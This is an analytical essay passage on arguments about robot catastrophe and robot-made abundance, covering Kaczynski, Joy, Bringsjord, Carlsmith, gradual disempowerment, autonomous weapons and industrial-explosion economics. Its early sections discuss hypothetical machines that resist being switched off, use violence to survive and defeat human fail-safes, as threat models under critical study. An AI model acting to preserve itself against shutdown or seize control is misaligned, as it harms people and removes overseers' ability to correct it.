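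The pauses are a weak test of Kaczynski's argument. The companies mainly interrupted training and testing, which few outsiders depended on. Withdrawing a system that already ran hospitals or power stations would be much harder. The companies also acted voluntarily, and competition may make them less willing to pause again. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Google announced a new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, within a week of OpenAI's September pause.

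## Whether the three claims together imply catastrophe

Even if robots could reproduce without people, would use violence to survive, and had no working fail-safe, it wouldn't follow that they would destroy, enslave or displace humanity. Wolves breed without human help, fight when cornered and have no built-in fail-safe, yet people exterminated them across most of western Europe. Smallpox came much closer to a catastrophe, killing roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, but vaccination had wiped it out by 1980.

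The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that the robots would defeat people who had armies and perhaps obedient robots of their own. Moravec and others supply this premise by assuming that robots will become much more intelligent than people. The argument depends heavily on that assumption, because robots no cleverer than wolves would be only a nuisance even if all three claims were true of them. A much cleverer machine might be dangerous even if it could not reproduce.

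### How the chances combine

Suppose someone gives each of the three claims an even chance of being true. The numbers in this example are illustrations, not estimates. If the claims are independent, so that learning whether one is true doesn't change the chance that another is true, the chance that all three are true is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or one in eight.

But the claims are probably linked. Robots that could reproduce would not need human-run factories, so they would have less reason to spare people, and switching off one robot would leave its copies running. If the chance that robots could reproduce is 0.5, and this would raise the chance of each of the other two claims to 0.8, the chance that all three are true is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32.

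The link could also work the other way. A robot with plenty of copies loses little when somebody switches it off, so it may have less reason to fight. The last row of the table shows this case.

| Illustration | Robots reproduce | They use violence, if they reproduce | No fail-safe works, if both are true | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent claims | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Reproduction makes the others likelier | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
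| Reproduction makes violence less likely | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

Someone can move from the first row to the second without changing how likely they think each claim is on its own. If robots have an even chance of being able to reproduce, and violence has a chance of 0.8 if they can and 0.2 if they can't, the overall chance of violence is still 0.5. When three claims each have an even chance, the chance that all are true can be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how they are linked, so it is a mistake to multiply their separate chances. The fourth premise lowers the result. If the robots in the second row had an even chance of winning, the chance of catastrophe by this route would be 0.16.

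The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith avoided this mistake in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided the danger into six steps, none of which requires a robot to build a copy of itself, and estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had happened. His estimates of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent multiply to about 5 percent, and he later raised his overall figure to more than 10 percent.

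That points to a second mistake, which is to overlook other routes to the same end. Suppose a robot revolt has a chance of 0.125 and two other kinds of catastrophe have a chance of 0.1 each. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.875 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.29

Suppose an engineer proves that robots can never reproduce without people. That rules out the revolt, but the total probability of catastrophe falls only to 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19. This calculation also assumes that the catastrophes are independent, which may be wrong. The original total could be as high as 0.325 if no two of them could happen together, or as low as 0.125 if the other two could happen only as part of a revolt.

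### Bringsjord's reply to Joy

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, thought people should worry about one of the other routes. In 2008 he published a reply to the part of Joy's essay that deals with AI and robots. He accepted that the future might be dark, but argued that nobody could know this from Joy's reasoning. His criticisms concern three premises:

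- Intelligent machines will leave people either dependent on them or at the mercy of a small elite, as Kaczynski argued.
- Human minds are software, which could run in one body or another.
- Robots could have a will of their own.

Bringsjord called Kaczynski's argument fallacious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, which he co-wrote, says its pattern "certainly appears to be flatly invalid", though it doesn't assess the argument. Kaczynski says that people *might* drift into dependence and that an elite *may* kill everyone else, but this doesn't show that either will happen. His two cases also leave out others, such as elected governments or millions of separate owners keeping control of the machines. These faults are serious if the argument is a prediction but matter less if it is a warning, because a disaster can be worth preventing even if it isn't certain.

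The second premise is a version of computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation. Bringsjord said that Joy, Moravec and Hillis all took it for granted that a person is ultimately software, which he considered "a pretty big assumption". He noted that even some computationalists think of people as embodied creatures, not pure software. He also saw no progress towards describing consciousness in terms a machine could use. If he is right, Joy's idea that people could turn themselves into robots is doubtful. But the objection does little to weaken a forecast of violent machines, because Omohundro's chess robot could be dangerous without a human mind.

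### How the toddler test has aged

Bringsjord also offered a short argument against computationalism itself:

1. If computationalism is true, the world's best scientists and engineers will succeed in building a machine with human cognitive powers within some number of years, *n*, counted from 1950.
2. They have not succeeded within *n* years.
3. So computationalism is false.

He had asked believers how many years of failure would make them doubt their view, and none had given him a number. He thought 50 years was enough, especially since nobody had built a machine that could converse as well as a sharp toddler.

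That evidence has gone, because language models now hold long conversations about law, medicine and mathematics, which no toddler can do. Someone could still defend the second step by naming another human ability that machines lack, but they might have to replace that example too. The first step was weak even in 2008, because computationalism doesn't imply any deadline. Centuries of failed attempts to build flying machines before 1903 did not show that powered flight was impossible.

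The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport, who agreed to argue against Bringsjord in a planned book, set a stricter standard. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of thinking can't be computed, and that no such proof has won general acceptance. By that standard, no number of years of failure could settle the matter. Fluent machines don't prove computationalism either, since Searle would say that they produce the right words without understanding them.

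Bringsjord said that his case against Joy didn't depend on the argument from 50 years of failure. He could no longer use the state of the technology to suggest that human-level machines are far off, but he has other grounds for thinking they will never arrive. According to a talk announcement from Aarhus University, he claimed to have deduced by "armchair" reasoning that human minds will always be superior to computing machines.

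### Robots without free will

To attack the third premise, Bringsjord used a robot in his laboratory called PERI. It held a globe that represented the Earth, and its program made it either keep hold of the globe (a good act) or drop it (a bad one). Humans had written the program, so in his view they had made the choice. They could add a random factor so that the robot surprised them, but then the outcome would depend on chance, and the robot still wouldn't be acting freely.

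Sullins objects in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* that the same reasoning might rule out free will in people. People don't freely choose the culture, education and brain chemistry that shape what they want. Simon (2020) defended Bringsjord in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, replying that parents don't select each of their child's genes, while a programmer determines everything a robot can do. This contrast was fair for PERI, but it fits poorly with machines that learn from huge collections of text and video. Their developers choose the training method and the data but don't write the individual responses, and often can't predict them.

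A robot doesn't need free will to be dangerous, though free will matters when a court has to decide whom to blame. A guided missile has no will and can kill its owner's enemies, or its owner if a fault turns it around.

Bringsjord concluded that the danger is "what some of us may do with robots" (a line Simon quotes), not the robots themselves. This is closer to Joy's position than it sounds, since Joy also feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

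In slides for a 2006 talk, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord warned that if robots in hospitals, police forces and armies behave immorally, "we are killed, or worse". He proposed that a robot should perform an action only if it can prove that the action is permissible. Human overseers would choose an ethical code and translate it into a deontic logic, a formal language for what is permitted, forbidden or obligatory. Before each action, a computer would look for a proof and express it in plain English. In *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (2006), Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello hoped this method would rule out the scenario in which malicious robots take over the world.

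His example is a hospital where one robot cares for a patient on life support and another cares for a stable patient who badly needs an expensive painkiller. One ethical code obliges the robots to end the life support and delay the painkiller, while another forbids both. The logic works equally well with either code, so a proof shows only that the robot is obeying its overseers, which doesn't protect the patients if the overseers have chosen a cruel code. The robot also has to recognise the situation correctly. If it mistakes one patient for another, it could kill someone even though its proof is flawless.

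### Owners who use robots against other people

An owner could cause a disaster with robots that satisfy none of the three claims. People could build the robots in ordinary factories, the robots might not care whether they survived, and their off switches could work perfectly, as long as only the owner could use them. Such robots would be useful to a tyrant because they obey, which also makes them safe for their owner.

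Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their violence, and those people can refuse. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides after days of shooting at protesters, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the same day. An army of obedient robots would not have changed sides. This gives Kaczynski's fear of a small elite a definite mechanism, because the elite would no longer need workers, soldiers or police.

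Powerful machines might make intelligence as unequal between people as force. Hibbard (2005) argues in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* that the social contract has gradually moved towards equality, helped by people's roughly equal intelligence. Nobody is a thousand times cleverer than their neighbour, but the owner of a powerful machine might in effect be. Hibbard proposes a broad political movement to regulate the motives designers give machines. It would have to succeed while ordinary people still had enough power to impose rules on the owners.

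Weapons are the most direct danger. Sullins distinguishes remotely controlled robots, such as the Predator drone, from autonomous ones that make at least some major decisions using their own programming. A person still decides whom to attack with a remote-controlled weapon, though Sullins suspects that distance makes it easier to decide to kill. An autonomous weapon takes over some of that decision. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Kargu-2, a drone that could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel didn't establish that any of these weapons had chosen and killed a person by itself.

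Competition encourages armies to remove the human operator. If two drones meet and only one has to wait five seconds for permission to fire, the other will usually win. *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, warns that commanders might come to see human oversight as "a strategically intolerable delay". Jamming has a similar effect. In Ukraine, it has given both armies a reason to use drones that can steer themselves through the last part of an attack after losing contact with the operator. Each army might prefer that everyone keep a person in charge, but neither wants to be the only one that does.

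The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because robots don't panic or take revenge. This may be true if the army using them wants to obey those laws, but an army that doesn't can leave the laws out of the program.

Russell has warned that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because one person could launch any number of them without an operator for each. But a massacre, or a dictatorship in one country, falls far short of the enslavement of humanity. Rival states would have robots too, and the weapons' owner would need a steady supply of chips, explosives and batteries. To enslave humanity, one owner or a small alliance would have to get so far ahead that nobody else could resist.

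### De Garis's war over superior machines

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains from electronic circuits that evolved, predicted that people would fight over whether to build superior machines before any existed. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he divided future humanity into "Cosmists", who want to build these "artilects" (artificial intellects) and regard doing so almost as a religious duty, and "Terrans", who want to prevent it because artilects might exterminate humanity. He expected the war to come late in the twenty-first century and kill billions of people.

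His argument depends on how much each side thinks is at stake. Terrans would consider even one artilect unsafe. As machines improved, Terrans would feel they had to attack before it was too late, and Cosmists would expect the attack and arm themselves. For example, suppose Terrans believe that artilects have a 50 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, an expected loss of four billion lives. A war that killed one billion but was certain to stop the machines would seem to them the lesser evil. Such a war could start even if none of the three claims about robots were true, as long as many people feared they would be.

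The calculation changes if the war might fail. If it has only a one-in-ten chance of stopping the machines, the expected deaths are 1 + (0.9 × 0.5 × 7) = 4.15 billion, compared with 3.5 billion if the Terrans did nothing. War can also speed up the technology that one side wants to prevent, as the Second World War did with nuclear weapons. A Terran who thought this through would try treaties, inspections and sanctions first.

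De Garis got his forecast of billions of deaths partly by extending the rising death tolls of major wars since the early nineteenth century. No war since 1945 has come near the toll of the Second World War, so the trend is poor support for his forecast. His two sides would also be hard to turn into armies, because people who disagree about AI live in the same countries and often work in the same companies.

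Still, some people do discuss using force. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large AI training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He proposed this to enforce an agreement between states, not as a war between believers, but a nuclear-armed state that had rejected the agreement might not see the difference. A conflict like that seems more plausible than a worldwide civil war between Cosmists and Terrans.

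### Losing influence without a fight

People might also lose control of their future without a war or even a decision to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that steady AI progress could lead to an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the economy, culture and the state, even without hostile machines or any single great advance in what AI can do.

In their account, people can influence these institutions because the institutions have needed them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence through votes and purchases, and by refusing to take part. As machines become better and cheaper substitutes, companies that keep human workers lose business to those that don't. People then earn less and have less to bargain with. The owners of the machines can spend their growing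 wealth on lobbying for rules that favour more automation, while AI systems produce more of what people read and watch. Changes in one institution therefore weaken people's position in the others.

Suppose a government collects 100 in taxes, 80 from people's wages and 20 from companies that own machines. A general strike would threaten most of its revenue, so it has to listen to workers. If the proportions reverse, the same strike threatens only 20. The workers can still vote, but the government has lost one of its main reasons to respect those votes. Some oil-rich states already get most of their revenue without taxing their citizens much, and many of them are undemocratic. Norway is an oil-rich democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

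This account fills a gap in Kaczynski's argument by explaining why people would keep handing over power even if they could see where it was leading. A company that refused to automate might go bankrupt. The account also resembles Moravec's forecast of robot industries that outbid people for land and energy. The claim about fail-safes still applies in a different form, because each machine may have a working off switch but nobody can afford to use enough of them.

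*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one version of this process, in which companies use AI widely and people lose their jobs and eventually can't afford basic necessities. The paper also describes a version in which many small disruptions weaken society until some critical event sets off a catastrophe. Because no single AI system causes the harm, testing systems one at a time would not prevent it. Much of the protection would have to come later, from managing how society uses AI and making sure that people's needs are met. But redistribution could keep people alive and comfortable without restoring their political influence.

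*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume that technological progress continues without interruption as people lose power. That assumption needs a defence, because AI companies depend on customers with money, reliable electricity and governments that protect their property. Mass unemployment could reduce their sales, and angry voters could elect politicians who tax or shut down data centres.

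The strength of the objection depends on when the backlash comes. An early backlash could stop the process, because companies and governments would still need people. A later one might fail, because by then machine-run companies could be trading mostly with one another and robots could be guarding the data centres. Interrupting the process could also cause great suffering if society relied on AI for food and electricity and the systems failed. The objection therefore weakens the case for a smooth decline more than the case for disaster.

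Kulveit and colleagues call for more research, data collection, international coordination and regulation. Researchers could begin by tracking what share of government revenue comes from wages and whether governments respond less to voters as that share falls. If governments kept responding to voters even where wages had become a minor source of revenue, the mechanism would be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

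## Whether robot labour would bring abundance

The salvation scenario starts with much the same machines as the damnation scenario, but in this version they stay obedient and go to work. Its first promise, abundance, contains three claims:

- Output will soar.
- Prices will collapse.
- Everyone will share the gains.

Robots could multiply output without making consumer goods more plentiful, by building mostly weapons and more robots. Even if prices collapsed, people who had lost their wages might still be unable to afford what they need.

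### Moravec's pensioners

Moravec saw that the third claim was the difficult one. In his 1993 forecast, robots take over farming and manufacturing, and almost everyone makes a living by serving or amusing other people. A service economy works today because farm and factory workers spend part of their wages on services, and service workers spend that money on food and goods. Because robots don't buy services, money would flow into the robot industries and stop coming back. In what he calls the "ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

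Robot owners would stop making goods that most people couldn't buy long before the warehouses were full. They would switch to things that other owners wanted, such as yachts or more factories, and most people would still go without.

Moravec described two ways to get income from robot labour to people without jobs. They could own shares in companies, which would keep paying dividends after replacing their last workers. In the early 1980s James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, suggested giving every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries. Alternatively, a government could top up the public pension from taxes on robot companies and gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth", until nearly everyone was a pensioner.

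His evidence that people could live this way came from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where foreign labour paid for by oil does the work that robots would do. Citizens get free health care and education and undemanding government jobs, and most seem content. This is fair evidence that a society can live on income it hasn't earned, but poor evidence that everyone would share the gains, because the foreign workers outnumber the citizens in Kuwait and the Emirates and don't get the same benefits. A robot economy could likewise provide for the citizens of a few countries and leave out everybody else.

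### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagined a self-building factory on Earth rather than the Moon. People would make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. Those robots would then run the whole supply chain, from mines to factories, and build more robots, chip plants and data centres. He thought robots that could do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027, and expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s.

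Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects slower growth and worries more about who benefits from it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeated his view that economies might sustain growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. Output would double about every seven years at the lower rate and every four at the higher, compared with every 35 years in a rich country growing at 2 percent. He also warned that AI could disrupt half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and concentrate wealth among very few people. He therefore accepts the first claim and treats the failure of the third as a serious danger.

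Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, makes all three claims. Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV* (2025) promises "sustainable abundance", and in November 2025 Musk said that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years and that money would eventually stop mattering. The French site Tesla Mag reports in *Optimus* that Tesla's 2026 annual report devotes a whole page to a sentence by Musk about an age of abundance, opposite a picture of the company's humanoid robot.

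*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) quotes Musk's claim that Tesla's humanoid robot could bring in $30 trillion in revenue, about a quarter of what the world produces in a year. If Musk meant annual revenue, and each robot sold for $30,000, Tesla would have to sell a billion robots a year. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that about 16,000 humanoids were made worldwide in 2025.

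### Machines that build machines

A company that already has a lathe for every worker gains little by buying more lathes. This is why rich economies consume most of what they make. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) says that Americans consume about four-fifths of their output and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If each new lathe came with a robot to run it, each would add as much to output as the one before. Output would then be limited by how fast machines could make more machines rather than by the number of workers.

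Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought set out three stages of this process in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). First, AI systems direct human workers, so people with little training can do skilled jobs. Next, robots replace the people in factories that build more robots. Finally, nanotechnology replaces the factories. Davidson and Hadshar expected each stage to be faster than the one before, with robot factories doubling their numbers in about a year at first. The last stage has by far the weakest support because it needs something like the molecular machines that Drexler and Smalley argued about, which nobody has built.

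Binder tested the second stage against government input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. Binder assumed that AI could do all the cognitive work that people do, and treated robots and computer chips as two more products that the economy had to make for itself. He then used von Neumann's method for finding an economy's fastest possible growth, and calculated that output could double about once a year.

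The estimated doubling time stays short under less favourable assumptions. Even with construction delays, it is well under two years. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changes it, because they are a small part of total output. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

The tables have a good record in ordinary use. In 1945 their inventor, Wassily Leontief, used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. But that economy ran on human workers and familiar methods, while Binder applies the tables to one with no human workers. He considers his estimate conservative, because factories designed for robots should do better than ones designed for people.

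His fastest-growing economy would also make machinery, materials, energy and factories, but very little for households. The first claim could therefore be true for years before the other two were.

Prices might even rise at first. Binder also modelled what would happen if the necessary AI arrived today, before the robots and automated factories exist. Investors would outbid everyone else for machine tools and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive, and factories might hire more people for a while. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity supply would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

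He estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, which would take about three and a half years at one doubling a year, or five and a half at one every 20 months, not counting the slow start.

### The work left over

The argument for abundance assumes that machines can do every job the growing economy needs. Suppose instead that a house takes 100 hours of labour and robots can do only 80 of them. Without robots, a crew with 100 hours available can build one house. With robots, each house needs 20 human hours, so the same crew can build five, but adding more robots would not let it build a sixth in that time.

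The same calculation applies to a whole economy if tasks must be done in fixed proportions. When machines take over a share *s* of all labour hours, output can rise to at most 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times its previous level.

| Share of labour hours automated | Largest possible rise in output | Years to get there if output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.0 |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.3 |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.3 |
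| 95% | 20 times | 4.3 |
| 99% | 100 times | 6.6 |

By Binder's measure of worldwide prosperity, automating 80 percent of labour would fall well short, and robots would have to take over more than 90 percent. If people still had to handle one task in 20, he says, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then somebody would probably have automated the rest. That is possible, but the remaining tasks would be the hardest to automate, so a period of very fast growth might be followed by a long wait.

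The limit is lower if people can't move into the work that remains. In the house example, the crew builds five houses only if everyone can do the work that robots can't, which takes 20 hours per house. If only half of the people whose jobs disappeared can learn to do it, the crew has 60 useful hours instead of 100 and builds three houses.

But assuming fixed proportions is also too strict because people look for ways to use less human work when it becomes the expensive part of something. Builders switch to prefabricated walls, and shops let customers scan their own groceries. Each such change raises the ceiling on output, even if robots can't do any more tasks than before.

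Robots substitute less well for people in jobs where people want a human to do the work. Binder mentions babysitting and singing as jobs that people may want to reserve for humans, and argues that this needn't stop factories from multiplying. He is right about the factories, but abundance also includes services such as nursing, which a hundredfold increase in steel would do little to provide.

### Land, energy and rank

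Physical limits seem to leave room for a lot of growth. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after output has grown severalfold, and expects the climate to limit coal and gas use before supplies run short. An economy that relied on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in ore prices would barely slow growth. But new mines take a long time to open. The International Energy Agency has put the average time from discovery to production at more than 16 years.

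Output could not double every year for long on Earth. The world uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts. If energy use kept pace with output, 12 doublings would bring it to about 82,000 terawatts, roughly all the sunlight that the planet's surface absorbs. Output would by then be about 4,000 times today's, so abundance would still be possible within this limit.

Regulation is a more immediate obstacle. Binder thinks it would slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, because allowing the robots would make a country so much richer that some country would always do it. This is a good argument about factories, which can move elsewhere, but housing can't. Homes in London and San Francisco are expensive largely because planning rules and scarce land restrict building, and free robot bricklayers would change neither. Moravec hoped that people with fast communications and personal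 robots would move to places with more room. Some office workers did leave the big cities after 2020, but not enough to make those cities cheap.

Some goods are scarce by definition. The economist Fred Hirsch called them "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), because their value depends on having what others don't. Robots could build every family a mansion, but they couldn't give every family the best view in town. Companies would also have a reason to keep people wanting things. Moravec predicted that ordinary goods would become too cheap to be profitable, so robot companies would have to keep inventing new ones and would study their customers' minds closely enough to steer what they wanted.

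Robots may make some things much cheaper but not others, and prices have already moved apart in this way. Since 2000, television prices in the United States have fallen by more than 90 percent after adjusting for quality, while the prices of hospital care and college tuition have more than doubled. Suppose a household spends 40 percent of its budget on things that robots could make almost free, and 60 percent on rent, care and schooling, which they couldn't. Its cost of living would fall by at most 40 percent, so it would be poorer than before if its wages fell by half.

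### What economists expect

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, looked for signs of such an explosion in the statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he reasoned that growth would take off only if computers and information could readily replace other inputs. If they could, productivity growth should be speeding up and owners of capital should be taking a rising share of income. He devised seven such tests, and American data failed most of them. The measures that did move in the predicted direction were changing so slowly that a singularity would still be many decades off.

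His data came from before the spread of language models, and an economy approaching a threshold might show few signs of it beforehand. The tests are more useful as a list of what to watch. If robots were replacing workers on a large scale, capital's share of income should climb much faster than it has.

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, estimated the effect of AI from the bottom up in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from a finding that AI could affect about 20 percent of American work tasks, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years. That comes to 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested a saving of about 14.4 percent of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives

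0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or a rise in productivity of about 0.7 percent over the whole decade.

These estimates depend heavily on their inputs. In 2024 Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into Acemoglu's framework, and their middle estimate was about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, ten times his. Binder complains that a laureate's widely cited estimate of about 1 percent of GDP, apparently Acemoglu's, assumes that AI will stay at its 2023 level for ten years. This criticism is fair, since AI has already improved a great deal.

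Even with more optimistic inputs, Acemoglu's formula would not produce Binder's answer. If AI took over half of all tasks and saved twice as much on each, the formula would still give only 0.5 × 0.288, or about 14 percent over the decade. It counts the saving from doing today's work more cheaply but leaves out machines that build more machines. Acemoglu estimates what AI will do for an economy where people still do most of the work, while Binder estimates what would happen once they didn't have to, so their numbers don't contradict each other.

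More recent papers try to connect the two cases. Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential for growth, from accessory work, which isn't. If machines can eventually do all the bottleneck work, output grows in step with computing power even if people keep some of the other jobs. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti are more cautious in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), because they treat production as a chain whose weak links hold back the rest. The disagreement is now mostly about how many weak links can't be automated, and for how long.

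### Who would own the robots

The tasks that robots cannot do limit abundance, but they also protect wages. In the house example, human labour is the only scarce input. If robots cost almost nothing and everyone can do the remaining work, wages could rise as much as fivefold, because builders would compete for people to do the 20 hours of work that robots cannot.

Wages would fall for work that a robot can do equally well. Binder's example is a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour, which pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If the robot lasted five years, it would cost about 70 cents an hour before electricity and repairs, and few employers would pay a person much more than that. Tasks that only people can do limit output but also protect wages, and both effects would end once machines took over the last of those tasks. In Restrepo's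 model, wages end up at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. People would then need some other way to get a share of what the robots produce.

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed that the US government tax large companies and privately held land at 2.5 percent of their value each year, taking shares from the companies and cash from the landowners, and distribute both to every adult. He thought this could pay each adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. The plan resembles Albus's trusts, except that the government would acquire the shares gradually.

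These remedies depend on output having already soared. Suppose all the shares in American companies were worth $60 trillion and paid out 4 percent a year. If the government took every share and divided the payout among some 265 million adults, each would get about $9,000 a year. With five times the profits, each would get $45,000, which many people could live on. But someone who lost a job early in the boom, before profits had grown that much, would get too little to live on.

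The tax base also has to stay where it is taxed. Moravec warned that communities that taxed robot companies too heavily would drive them away and learn "modesty of expectation". Land can't move, so the land tax is the more reliable half of Altman's plan. Some countries may also have few robot companies to tax. Chinese manufacturers made more than 97 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Other governments could tax the use of imported robots instead, but their own companies would then face higher costs than competitors abroad.

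Alaska has run a small version of a citizens' trust since 1982. It invests part of the state's oil income and pays every resident a dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. The payments show that such a scheme can work and stay popular for decades. But since 2016, the state's politicians have repeatedly paid less than the original formula would have provided when they needed the money for something else. A pension for all humanity would depend on voters who could prevent such cuts, at a time when governments might need those voters less.

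### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Manufacturers are shipping humanoid robots in growing numbers, but the exact number is unknown. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that the research company Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, while its rival Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese manufacturers alone. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing its nine-month total above 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, or about 95,000 for each of those robots.

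Denain and Rivière found that humanoid production had been doubling every six months, but they doubted that the trend meant much. Most of the robots could do little useful work, and customers bought them mainly for research or marketing.

Humanoid robots have begun to move beyond trials in places where their appearance is part of the job. The Chinese manufacturer AGIBOT expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. Galbot's robots have gone from a trial to everyday operation in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan. Factories and warehouses are still mostly at the experimental stage, although some AGIBOT robots already load machines and help with assembly, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). These workplaces matter most for an industrial explosion, and the research firm Counterpoint expects clearer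 growth in them in the first half of 2027.

Tesla started building Optimus on a production line in Fremont, California, in October 2026 (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 (ETV Bharat, *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production*, 2026). Tesla has not published how many it has made. It has delayed deliveries to late 2027, and the hands, durability and AI all need more work before customers get any (Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, 2026). Musk has also said that large-scale production could come around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, December 2026).

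Twenty thousand a week is just over a million a year, and the world doesn't yet make enough parts for that. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, precise gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière calculate that today's supply of the scarcest types would cover about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any. They expect supply to grow, and think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027.

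Shipment figures also don't measure how much a robot does on its own. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 home robot, NEO, in October 2025, it said that a remote operator would guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. For those chores, a person still does the work from somewhere else. Factories have better examples. Figure said in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, during about 1,250 hours of work over 11 months. By the company's count, the robots worked about two-thirds as many hours as one full-time employee would have in that time.

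How soon such robots become useful may depend on their reliability. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) recalled that customers rejected transport and security robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over somebody's foot. He found that customers would forgive a robot a "sick day" after six months without trouble.

Figure's totals work out at 72 parts an hour. A robot that handled 99 percent of parts correctly at that rate would fail about once every 83 minutes. To work continuously for six months without a failure, it would have to handle more than 300,000 parts in a row correctly. But customers may not need such reliability if someone is nearby to fix failures. If each failure took a person five minutes to fix, one attendant could look after about 16 robots. That would remove most of the human labour from the job, as long as the failures were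 harmless.

### Whether robots can learn to use their hands

In September 2025 Brooks argued that money spent on training today's humanoids to be dexterous was largely wasted. Tesla and Figure planned to teach their robots by showing them videos of people using their hands. They hoped to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where engineers had trained systems to find patterns in huge amounts of data.

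Brooks replied that those systems never learned from raw data alone. Engineers first put the sound, images or text into a form that kept what mattered to people, using methods that grew out of telephones, cameras and writing. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. Video omits touch, and with it much of what hands do. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks described an experiment in Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long.

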